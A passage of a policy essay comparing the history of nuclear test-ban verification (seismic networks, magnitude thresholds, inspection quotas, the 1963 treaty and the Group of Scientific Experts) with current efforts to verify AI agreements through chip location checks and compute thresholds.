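The later count also gives a rough answer to the dispute over one kiloton. The 1981 formula for Nevada puts a kiloton at magnitude 3.92, and by the tenfold rule about 9,000 earthquakes a year are comparable. The 1992 formula for the Soviet site in Kazakhstan puts a kiloton at 4.45, which gives about 2,700. The experts' original estimate of 10,000 was therefore nearly right for Nevada, and the Soviet figure of 3,000 was nearly right for the Kazakh site, where the Soviet Union would later do most of its testing. The Soviet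 figure was close by luck, because the Soviet scientists were arguing about American tests and nobody had yet set off an underground nuclear explosion at the Kazakh site. The American figure of 25,000 was much too high for either site.

Identification improved for simple reasons. Lynn Sykes and other seismologists showed that 90% of events at magnitude 4.5 or above could only be earthquakes, because they happened more than 30 kilometres underground or more than 25 kilometres out to sea. Seismologists could identify the other 10% by comparing surface waves with interior waves. Richards and Zavales think the standard stations installed in the early 1960s, with some additions in Europe and Asia, could have been used to police a ban on underground tests above magnitude 4.75.

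Nobody built the Geneva network, so its performance has to be inferred from other networks. The 1996 treaty's monitoring system has 170 seismic stations, the same number planned for the Geneva network. Only 50 of them send data continuously, but those 50 should detect events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Europe, Asia and North America, which is significantly better than anyone in 1960 expected of the whole Geneva network. Richards and Zavales conclude that the Geneva network would have detected events down to about magnitude 3. The United States was asking for magnitude 4, where signals are ten times as strong. They also find that decoupling is far less practical than people thought in 1963.

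This comparison probably makes the Geneva design look slightly better than it was, since the newer stations have modern instruments and computers. The critics of 1959 were also right about first motion, the method the experts had relied on. If the posts had opened in 1961, seismologists would have spent a few years recording events they had no good way to identify. The network would have worked eventually, though for reasons its designers didn't know about. It would have been fair in 1959 to say that nobody had shown how to monitor a comprehensive ban, but it was a mistake to treat this as a permanent limit of seismology.

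### The dispute over chip location

Location checks for AI chips have run into similar trouble since 2025, but in their case it began with suspicion about their purpose. In May 2025, a bipartisan group in Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require manufacturers to make exported chips trackable. According to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, the bill also left room for further measures, including remote kill switches.

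That summer China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia* reports that Washington had just lifted its restrictions on exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips*, the agency demanded documents about an alleged backdoor. A news report reposted in Aggregoctt's *Nvidia warns of disaster* quotes the agency's claim that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. The American bill required or allowed for the same features, but the agency described them as already present in chips on sale.

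Nvidia answered both governments in August 2025 with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in which its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He compared the idea to the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s to which the government would have held spare keys. The company's main argument was that such features would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

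This is a good argument against a kill switch. It has less force against a location check, which doesn't have to be secret and can't turn anything off, although an attacker could try to steal the key that a chip uses to sign its replies. The bill's sponsors had made the two easy to confuse by putting a narrow claim about a chip's location next to an open-ended power to add controls. A Chinese official reading the bill could not know whether American manufacturers would end up installing a location check or a kill switch.

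The accusation did not stop the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. That version requires location checks, obliges chipmakers to report suspected diversion and directs the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By November the Senate had added the act to its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that in early December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the act in the final defence bill. Congress still had to vote on that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

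According to Eastland, the act now calls for "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". The Commerce Department could therefore change methods if one fails, which the Geneva experts' specifications did not allow.

Nvidia has changed its position too. An industry group that includes the company had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that Nvidia would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* explains that the software estimates where chips are from their data and from network delays. Nvidia had earlier warned about remote off switches. Fleet Intelligence has no such switch and no GPS device,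 and customers install it on their own servers, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*.

Engineers had arguably not answered the "untested" objection. Nvidia had a working product by then, but it announced the requirement in the same week that, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, its chief executive was due before three congressional committees. Software that a customer installs is a weak check on a customer who wants to smuggle chips. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the software covers just over 100,000 chips, about 2.5% of the number that Nvidia is thought to have shipped in 2023 alone. Nvidia also plans physical inspections but has not disclosed any penalties.

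Location checks have therefore gained credibility in Washington as a tool against China, which does little to make China more likely to accept them in a treaty. They would also miss much of what such a treaty has to cover. Nvidia's sales to Chinese data centres have fallen almost to zero, so China will increasingly train its models on domestically made chips, and American law can't require anyone to add location checks to those.

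### Beijing and the call to slow down

A proposal can lose credibility because of the positions presented alongside it, before anyone has examined a verification mechanism. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development of frontier AI. He wrote that this would need China's cooperation, but also that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world and that the United States should keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

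Chinese officials and state media responded mainly to the second half. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". These critics accused Amodei of helping the United States, while critics there accused him of helping China. On the same day as the ministry's response, President Trump described efforts to slow AI development as a "SICK conspiracy" that might let China overtake the United States.

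NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports that the ministry asked for "open and inclusive" development that benefits all countries. The ministry did not reject cooperation, or verification in particular. One of China's top security officials, Chen Yixin, had just published his own warning about AI in the hands of hostile forces. The row over the essay did not prevent the two governments from agreeing to their AI dialogue less than two weeks later. But if an American had attached a verification design to the same essay, Chinese officials would have had an easy reason to treat the design as part of the containment.

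### Why more monitoring can mean less agreement

States also have a strategic reason for this kind of suspicion. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Daley discusses, explain the rarity of arms control by a trade-off between transparency and security. A state needs to see enough of its rival to judge whether the rival is complying, but what it sees may also reveal weaknesses that it could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access would reassure one side and be safe for the other to give. The inspection quotas of early 1963 failed this test because Washington wanted at least seven inspections and Moscow would accept no more than three.

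The problem is worst where permitted and prohibited work go on in the same building and satellites and other outside monitoring can't distinguish them. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missiles in silos with biological weapons. Silos are large and immobile and have only one use. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and an inspector who looks closely enough to tell the difference may learn commercial secrets. An AI data centre is nearly as easy to see as a silo, but like a fermenter, it can be used for permitted or prohibited work. An inspector checking a training run there could learn how fast the country can mobilise its computing power.

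Nancy Gallagher, a historian of nuclear verification, adds that no measurement can settle how much monitoring is enough. Instruments' error rates rule out some positions, but governments decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. The standard can also rise as the instruments improve. In 1962 a panel under Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, estimated that the latest American plan could detect explosions in volcanic tuff down to 1.5 to 3 kilotons. Nitze then said tests below this limit would still let the Soviet Union study most of the important principles of weapon design. If so, the same was true in 1958, when the Western scientists at Geneva settled for a limit of five kilotons.

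Daley argued in August 2026 that in AI these problems make each other worse. Fear of spying leads a government to restrict what inspectors may see, and restricted access leaves doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand a higher standard, which requires more access and revives the fear of spying. AI speeds up the cycle because it makes harmless-looking records more revealing. A series of bare confirmations that a laboratory stayed under its limit could, when combined with satellite images and data on power use and hiring, show how often it runs experiments. A government must also consider what a rival might extract from stored records years later with better software. A more powerful monitoring system could therefore reduce the number of agreements that both sides would accept.

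The test-ban talks support only part of this. Soviet negotiators feared that inspectors would spy, and American opponents of a ban used doubts about seismology to ask for more access. But as seismology improved and researchers lowered their estimates of the number of Soviet earthquakes, the United States asked for fewer inspections. A new measurement can reverse the cycle if it resolves doubt without exposing anything else. A seismometer in Norway or Turkey records little of military value except explosions. Few AI mechanisms pick up so little, which is why Daley wants designers to build systems that let inspectors separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country check what they kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six small verification tasks, but nobody has done so for a whole agreement.

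### Testing with stated error rates

Daley proposes to counter manufactured doubt by testing mechanisms openly before they become a political issue. The testers would agree in advance on what kind of cheat to assume, disclose who funds them, publish confidence intervals and let others repeat the work. Where the details might teach someone to cheat, a panel that both sides trusted would keep the methods secret and release only the conclusions and the range of uncertainty. He expects this to make it harder for opponents to start a new engineering controversy whenever an agreement is close, but not to take the politics out of verification.

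The 1959 dispute gives some idea of how much this could help. American seismologists lowered RAINIER's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06, but both figures had a margin of error of 0.4 either way, more than twice the correction. By the tenfold rule, 0.4 of a unit multiplies or divides the number of earthquakes by 2.5. If the Geneva experts had applied the same margin to their count of earthquakes comparable to one kiloton, they would have reported a range of 4,000 to 25,000 instead of 10,000. The American estimate of 25,000 would then have fallen at the edge of the published range and the first Soviet estimate well inside it. Either would have been difficult to present as a refutation of the 1958 report.

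Openness might also have changed what the Americans believed about Soviet rock. In March 1960 Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT in a chamber in Kirgizia and reported that the signal matched that of a 5-kiloton explosion under the conditions of RAINIER. This was an early hint that explosions in parts of the Soviet Union might be much easier to detect than those in Nevada. Latter didn't accept the claim because the Russians had given no confirming details. His objection was reasonable, but the Soviet Union could have removed it by releasing the records. Richards and Zavales now find the claim about right.

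For a location check, testers could publish how often it wrongly reports that an honest customer's chip has moved, and how often it misses a chip that has. If one check in a thousand wrongly reports a move, monthly checks on 100,000 chips will raise about 100 false alarms a month. Officials who know this beforehand can plan to investigate the alarms. If they don't, the mechanism will look broken when the alarms arrive, and an honest customer may look guilty. Open testing would do less to settle the dispute between Nvidia and the Cyberspace Administration, because even if testers show that a location check works without an off switch, they can't prove that a complicated chip has no backdoor.

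Publishing a range also makes a proposal easier to attack politically. An opponent of the test ban would have quoted the 25,000 and left out the 4,000, so a range protects a proposal best when the governments have already agreed on how much error they will tolerate. A range also accounts only for the mistakes its author has thought of. Romney gave the senators a range of 100 to 500 events a year in the Soviet Union and China, but the right answer was about zero. He had allowed for some uncertainty in the records, but not for seismologists learning to read them better.

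## How early designs and numbers become fixed

In November 1959, American scientists went to Geneva to revise the 1958 estimates, which the Soviet scientists wanted to keep. Barth, who worked from the verbatim records, concludes that the Soviet scientist Fedorov mainly aimed to help the diplomats reach a test ban. The experts' report was the only technical basis both sides had accepted, so he defended it against any change.

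### The experts' report as a binding text

The Soviet government had been relying on the report for about a year. Richards and Zavales recount that the first Soviet draft treaty, introduced a few weeks into the 1958 talks, had five short articles and relied on the network the experts had recommended to check compliance. If the experts had overestimated the network, the draft treaty would no longer work.

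The Soviet agenda for the 1959 talks left out any revision of the experts' estimates. Fedorov treated the 1958 conclusions as scientific facts and the new American data as merely "views". By ordinary scientific standards, the new data deserved more weight, since the experts had extrapolated from one explosion and the Americans now had data from several. The older conclusions' one advantage was that scientists from both sides had endorsed them.

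Fedorov could keep the new data out because the report specified an instrument. The experts had written the specification to tell engineers what to install at a control post, but the Soviet delegation now used it to decide which records counted as evidence. If Fisk was right that no existing seismograph met the specification, this rule would have excluded all new evidence until somebody built one that did. The Americans muddied their case by also arguing that their own Benioff seismograph met it. They had made a better argument earlier in the year, when they reported that the Hardtack instruments had outperformed the equipment specified at Geneva in a study of small chemical explosions. (It is hard to see what equipment they meant if Fisk was right.)

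When the talks turned to magnitudes, Fedorov complained that the argument was "boiling down to horse-trading" and said there was no need to rewrite the 1958 agreement when so much was uncertain. Uncertainty helps whoever defends the existing position. Fedorov wanted to keep the agreed 1958 report and American opponents of a ban wanted to avoid a treaty, so both could cite the same doubtful data as a reason to change nothing.

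The Americans rejected Fedorov's reading of the report but kept using its design. In May 1960 they proposed a first phase of 47 control posts, 21 of them in the Soviet Union. The Soviet delegation answered with 68, with 15 on Soviet soil and more in the Southern Hemisphere, where the Western powers often tested. The diplomats were still bargaining over where to put the posts, although by then American scientists believed that even the full network of 170 could reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more.

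### One magnitude, three yields

In February 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests of magnitude 4.75 or above, and in March the Soviet Union accepted that threshold. Seismologists can measure magnitude from their own records, so the parties wouldn't have to agree on a test's yield before deciding whether it was legal. A magnitude limit also looks fair, because it is the same for both sides.

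The published formulas all have the form m = a + b log Y, so the yield at the limit follows from

log Y = (4.75 − a) / b

| Formula | a | b | log Y | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, about 1960 | 3.9 | 2/3 | 1.28 | 19 kilotons |
| Nevada, 1981 | 3.92 | 0.81 | 1.02 | 10.6 kilotons |
| Main Soviet site, 1992 | 4.45 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 2.5 kilotons |

The constant a is the seismic magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion. It differs by about half a unit between Nevada and the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, which corresponds to almost a fivefold difference in yield on the Soviet site's formula. The constant differs because the rock around a bomb affects how much of its energy goes into seismic waves, and the rock they travel through affects how much they weaken.

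American scientists got their first clear warning of this in December 1961, nearly two years after proposing the number. They had expected an explosion in salt to produce a signal about two and a half times weaker than the same explosion in tuff. But the three-kiloton GNOME explosion in salt produced a larger signal than the five-kiloton LOGAN explosion had in tuff.

Even within one country, a limit of magnitude 4.75 could have allowed tests of very different sizes. Project Vela's researchers found that an explosion in loose, dry soil produced a seventh of the signal it would in tuff and a fourteenth of the signal it would in granite. If the slope of the 1981 formula holds for all three materials, the limit would have allowed about 4.5 kilotons in granite, 10.6 in tuff and nearly 120 in loose soil. The crater from a large test in soil would probably reveal it, but a government would not need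 to hide a test that the limit allowed.

The Americans had meant the number to be provisional. They proposed joint research to lower it, and the Soviet Union agreed to take part. But a lower magnitude would not have made the limit fairer. At magnitude 4.0, the two later formulas give 1.3 kilotons for Nevada and 0.25 for Kazakhstan, so the ratio between them rises from about four to about five. To correct this imbalance, the parties would have had to reopen the choice of unit, and the United States would have had little reason to agree.

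The United States dropped the threshold of magnitude 4.75 in 1962, partly because magnitude was difficult to determine, so it never bound anyone. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, between the United States and the Soviet Union, instead limited underground tests to a yield of 150 kilotons. Analysts still have to estimate yield from magnitude, and the right formula depends on the test site. An explosion of 150 kilotons at the Soviet site has a magnitude of about 6.1, which an analyst using the Nevada formula would read as roughly 470 kilotons and report as a flagrant violation. But scientists can correct a formula without amending the treaty, whereas correcting a magnitude limit would have required an amendment.

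### Sealed stations as a substitute for inspectors

Six American and Soviet scientists suggested sealed automatic stations at the 1962 Pugwash conference. The seal kept the host country's staff away from the wiring, which Western experts did not trust them to leave alone. Because the stations needed no staff, they also met the objection of Soviet officials, who did not want foreign staff living on their territory.

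The six scientists' device could not replace on-site inspections, because seismic records at the time could not prove that a suspicious event was an explosion. Whatever the scientists had intended, the Soviet government still used the device to argue against inspectors, proposing in November that automatic stations replace both the internationally supervised stations and on-site inspections.

Several weeks later the Soviet Union suggested three sites and said that international personnel could help install the equipment, which was a substantial concession. The Western governments still refused to give up inspections, but they proposed that a group of experts discuss the boxes. The two sides then held private talks, which broke down over the number of stations. Both had accepted the device in principle, but Moscow wanted to use it to avoid inspections, whereas Washington wanted it to reduce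 the number of inspections needed.

Scientists who propose a mechanism without official roles gain access to governments partly because they don't represent one, but that also means they can't control what a government does with the idea. A government can adopt the part it likes and leave out the limitations. The six scientists couldn't have prevented the substitution, but they could have made it harder by stating in the same proposal which events would still need a visit.

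### How the inspection quota lost its rationale

Until 1960 Washington wanted technical criteria to trigger every inspection, and Moscow insisted that the number of inspections was a political matter. When the scientists tried to agree on criteria at the end of 1959, the Soviet delegation wanted to inspect only events that showed positive signs of an explosion. The Western delegates replied that nobody knew of any such signs. The Soviet side said the Western criteria would have opened most recorded events to inspection. A yearly quota avoided this argument by limiting the number of inspections without defining which events were suspicious.

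The first American quota, of February 1960, was based on the reasoning that visits to about 30% of unidentified events would deter cheating. If inspectors choose at random, a single secret test among the unidentified events has a 70% chance of escaping a visit. With k secret tests, the chance that inspectors visit at least one is 1 − 0.7^k, or 66% for three tests and 83% for five. A country that needed a series of tests would therefore have been taking a large risk. The calculation assumes that a visit finds proof, which is optimistic because investigators took more than two months to find any at RAINIER.

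| Period | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–59 | Inspect every unidentified event of a given size | Decide each case, with a veto |
| Early 1960 | About 20 a year, or 30% of unidentified events | No quota offered |
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1962 | A quota, used mainly in a part of Siberia with few earthquakes | None |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | None, then 2 to 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 3 |

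By late 1962 the 30% rule no longer gave a single number of inspections. With Vela's better earthquake records, it gave three to five a year above the old threshold of magnitude 4.75, but Washington now wanted to ban smaller tests too. The Soviet Union had about four times as many shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.0 as above 4.75. If the same share stayed unidentified, there would be about 43 to 64 suspicious events a year, and 30% of those is 13 to 19. The true figure was probably higher, because smaller events are harder to identify. Khrushchev's three inspections fit the rule at the old threshold, but the seven that Daley gives as Washington's figure in early 1963 don't fit it at either threshold.

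Under a percentage, the number of inspections would have fallen automatically as seismologists learned to identify more events. A fixed number changes only when a government gives way, so each reduction looks like a concession, even if the science has justified it. Moscow still had a reason to prefer a fixed number, because a percentage would have made the number of foreigners visiting Soviet sites depend on how many earthquakes Western seismologists failed to recognise.

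Khrushchev's figure was the more rigid of the two. It was three in both March 1961 and early 1963, although in between Moscow had refused all inspections for a time and American scientists had cut their estimate of Soviet earthquakes by more than half. The gap between three and seven was one of several obstacles to a comprehensive ban. Daley notes that the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the ban lacked the votes in the American Senate.

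### The treaty of 1963

The treaty included none of these designs or numbers. In August 1962 the United States and Britain introduced a draft for a comprehensive ban with an international commission and a much shorter draft for a ban that excluded underground tests. Moscow rejected both. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev announced that he would accept a ban that excluded underground tests, for the first time without an accompanying moratorium on them.

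Averell Harriman, who led the American delegation to Moscow, had instructions to try for a comprehensive ban first. Frank Press, the delegation's only seismologist, tried to meet Soviet colleagues but was told they were all unavailable. A few days later the Americans gave up on a comprehensive ban and presented the short draft of 1962, which the three governments adopted almost unchanged.

The treaty has five short articles. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and in any other environment if radioactive debris gets outside the territory of the state that set off the bomb. The debris clause was meant to stop a government from covering a surface explosion with a little earth and calling it underground. The treaty was open to every state and has no time limit. A member can leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.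 The treaty does not mention control posts, inspections or any international organisation, because the negotiators assumed that each side would watch the others with its own instruments.

The debris clause is the closest thing in the treaty to a threshold. It describes a physical result rather than a quantity, so nobody needed a conversion formula to apply it, and other states could look for the debris outside the tester's borders. It also let the parties test underground at any yield, as long as the debris stayed within their own territory. They and the other nuclear powers tested underground about once a week, on average, for thirty years.

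The harm from the early designs therefore came from their use as bargaining positions. Governments spent five years arguing over a network that nobody built, then reached agreement within two weeks of setting it aside. Agreement was possible only because they were willing to leave out the tests that the network was meant to detect.

### Compute thresholds in law and in draft treaties

Legislators have already written compute thresholds for AI into law. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, so its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report training above 10^26 FLOP. The order has since been revoked, but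 California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 uses the same threshold.

These laws allow training above the threshold and attach duties to it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would instead ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, wrote this draft treaty. They explain that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low, so they chose a figure slightly below what developers had used for some capable models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24.

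| Instrument | Training threshold | Effect above it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Extra duties for the developer | European Commission |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | Reports to the government | Revoked |
| California's 2025 act | 10^26 FLOP | Extra duties for the developer | State legislature |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibition | The treaty's governing bodies |

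Other draft agreements put the ban at different levels, even when they share a goal and use the same type of limit. Of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, four would make training illegal above a set limit. These limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. The two proposals with a limit of 10^27 also cap how fast a cluster may run, one at 10^19 operations a second and the other at 10^20. At full speed, a cluster at the lower cap would need about three years to reach the training limit, while one at the higher cap would need less than four months.

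### Why a fixed number drifts

A compute threshold is a substitute for what governments care about, which is capability. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. If the factor is g, then after t years a run of C operations can produce what now takes

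C × g^t

At g = 3, in about six years a run at the strictest proposed limit of 10^24 could produce what now takes 10^27. At g = 60, it could do so in about 20 months. The disagreement between the four draft bans therefore amounts to between 20 months and six years of progress. The estimates of g are so far apart that nobody could write a reliable advance schedule for lowering a limit.

There is also a case for raising the EU's threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. The threshold of 10^25 dates from 2023. If regulators want it to keep singling out the largest models, three years of that growth would justify raising it 64 times, to about 6 × 10^26. If they want it to catch the same level of capability as in 2023, even the slowest estimate of algorithmic progress would justify cutting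 it to a twenty-seventh, or about 4 × 10^23. The two results differ by a factor of about 1,700. The Act doesn't make clear which aim should take priority. It requires the Commission to amend the threshold to reflect "the state of the art", which suggests raising it as the largest models grow, but it also lists algorithmic improvements as a reason for amendment, which suggests lowering it.

In an agreement between rivals, the same limit could also restrict one side more than the other, as magnitude 4.75 would have. A country with better training methods would get a more capable model out of 10^24 operations. If its methods were a year ahead, its advantage would be at least threefold on these estimates, comparable to the fourfold difference between Nevada and Kazakhstan. Geologists could measure the rock, but laboratories keep their best methods secret, so neither side would know how unequal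 the limit was.

Developers can also get more from a finished model by using more computing each time someone uses it. The model may reason longer before answering, or produce many answers from which the developer's software selects the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 operations of training if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it uses more computing to answer. That would bring a model from the level of the revoked American threshold down to the MIRI limit without any advance in training methods. None of the regulatory regimes that Ansari compares, in the EU, the United States and Britain, imposes any duty on computing at the time of use. Ansari also lists cheaper ways to stay under a training threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller existing model or reusing parts of one.

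The MIRI proposal would restrict research on better algorithms so that a compute limit becomes outdated more slowly. This makes sense, since better algorithms allow more capable models to be trained within the same limit. But inspectors would then have a second prohibition to verify, and research leaves far less physical evidence than a data centre.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version of the draft on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also contains several numbers that depend on one another. It would allow groups of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside the monitored sites. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so even at full speed they would need two years to exceed the training limit of 10^24. But the limit for further training of an existing model is lower, at 10^23, and the same chips could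 pass that in 73 days. Real training runs at well below full speed, but even at 40% it would take only six months. Someone with a model from before the treaty and about $500,000 worth of chips could therefore break the treaty without owning anything that inspectors monitor. Lowering the chip limit could close the gap, but inspectors would then have many more owners to track.

### Whether anyone has revised a threshold

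The EU has the clearest power to change its threshold but has not used it. The Commission can amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't need a full vote of the European Parliament. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief member states that September on plans for an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to relieve their own companies, and experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and add a periodic review.

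In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the 10^25 threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later it still hadn't committed to a change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the following months. The EU then made its first substantive amendment to the Act, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that the duties for the largest models continued as planned. In September Ansari still listed 10^25 as in force.

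This is a milder case than Fedorov's, because nobody is claiming that the 2023 number is a scientific fact. The EU's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable in August 2026, and companies planning for them had reason to want a stable number. To revise it, the Commission would also have to decide whether the threshold is meant to single out the largest developers or to catch dangerous models. The governments that have lobbied for a change want a higher number, and companies that would come under a lower threshold have strong reason to oppose it.

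The US government never adjusted its threshold to new evidence either, and the threshold ended with the order that contained it.

### The case for a rough number

Supporters of compute thresholds concede most of this. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls compute a pragmatic but indirect proxy for risk. It argues that regulators can count operations objectively and act before a model is finished, whereas a capability test needs a model to test and may miss dangers that nobody thought to look for. Capability tests would instead help regulators recalibrate the threshold. Ansari, who is more critical, still regards a training threshold as a useful first screen. Daley thinks compute is defensible for now because a large training run needs so many chips and so much power that others can notice it in time, but he doesn't expect compute to remain a good measure.

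How well this reply works depends on what the rules require of models above the threshold. A rough number is good enough for the EU's risk assessments. If it is too low, some developers of harmless models have to write assessments, and if it is too high, regulators may miss a model, although they can still learn about it in other ways. Errors do more harm when the threshold triggers a ban. A limit that is too low prohibits useful work and gives governments a reason to leave the agreement, while one that is too high permits what the agreement is meant to prevent.

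The reply also depends on somebody changing the number in time. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* calls its own thresholds guesses and suggests that a real treaty might leave such figures out of its main text, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of nuclear inspections to separate agreements. Under the draft, the head of the treaty's agency could change a compute limit immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless a council of 15 states approved it. The council would decide by majority vote if it couldn't reach consensus within 24 hours.

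That procedure could probably keep up with the technology, but the United States and China would have to let a majority of other states tighten the limit on their AI industries against their wishes. In 1958 the Soviet Union wanted a veto over every inspection. The MIRI paper starts with a smaller council of only the United States and China, partly because fewer parties can change an agreement more quickly. But either member could block a change, and the one with better algorithms would have a reason to block a lower limit. Daley expects domestic opponents to exploit advances in training efficiency by arguing that each one has made the agreed measure obsolete. Some of them will be right, so governments would need to agree beforehand on what evidence justifies a new number.

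## Joint testing before any commitment

Governments can start collecting that kind of evidence before they have an agreement to revise. Rival governments can let their scientists test candidate mechanisms together, on the same events or the same machines, without committing to a treaty. An international group of seismologists worked this way for twenty years, and the monitoring network of the 1996 nuclear test ban grew out of its experiments.

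### The Group of Scientific Experts

Experts on seismic monitoring had met in Geneva on and off since 1958. After one such meeting, in July 1973, two Swedish defence researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelson, concluded that occasional meetings would never lead to anything concrete. They wanted a permanent group with a mandate from governments. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), written by one of the Italian experts, recounts how other delegations came to support the idea. On 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts.

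The conference asked the group to consider international measures "to detect and to identify seismic events" and to specify the stations, communication links and data centres that a monitoring system would need. The group had to choose its stations from those that countries already had or planned, so it could experiment without first having to build anything on foreign soil. The task did not commit any government to a ban, a number of inspections or an adequacy standard.

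American experts attended the first session that August. Soviet and British experts missed it but came to at least one of the next three, and a Chinese expert had joined by 1986. The group elected a Swedish chairman and a Norwegian secretary.

### Three global tests

In early trials in 1978, analysts at each station read the seismograms by eye and noted when each wave arrived and how large it was. Their national data centres sent these summaries by telex over weather services' links. Countries would send the full recordings only on request, for events of particular interest. A telex line carried about 80 bits a second, or less than a megabyte a day, which was too little to exchange recordings routinely.

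The group then ran three tests on a global scale.

| Test | Dates | What the stations sent | Where analysts combined it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1984 | Summaries, mostly over weather-service links | Up to four experimental centres |
| Second | 1991 | Summaries and recordings, over fast links | Up to four experimental centres (Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia) |
| Third | January 1995 to February 2000 | Data in real time | One prototype centre in Arlington |

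The changes from one test to the next suggest what the group had found lacking. An analyst who receives only a summary has to trust whoever read the seismogram, and the 1959 dispute had shown how differently two experts could read the same trace. Once satellite links could carry about three megabytes a day, the group added the recordings, so analysts could read the traces themselves. Four centres working from the same data can also produce four different lists of events, and by the third test there was only one centre.

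The third test was by far the largest. The group planned 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations, and more than 50 countries contributed stations, data or staff. The Arlington centre started with only seismic data and later added underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactivity measurements. Its staff added new functions every few months. Over five years they published reviewed lists totalling 99,212 events, about 53 a day.

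The treaty kept the division into primary and auxiliary stations but changed the numbers to 50 and 120. Its data centre in Vienna took over the software from Arlington by early 2002, and many of the group's members later worked for the new organisation or represented their governments there. But the diplomats opened negotiations in 1994, a year before the third test began, and finished in 1996, more than three years before it ended. The station numbers therefore came from an unfinished experiment, though the group had almost twenty years of experience by then.

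A more serious limitation is that the tests mainly used natural earthquakes. The tests showed that dozens of countries could collect and combine data every day, but nobody was trying to hide an explosion. The treaty also leaves each member state to judge what an event was, so the shared data centre never has to accuse anyone of cheating.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In May 1986, while the group worked on its second test, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's main test site. By July American seismologists were recording at the first of three stations in Kazakhstan. Each was very roughly 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site, much closer than the group had got.

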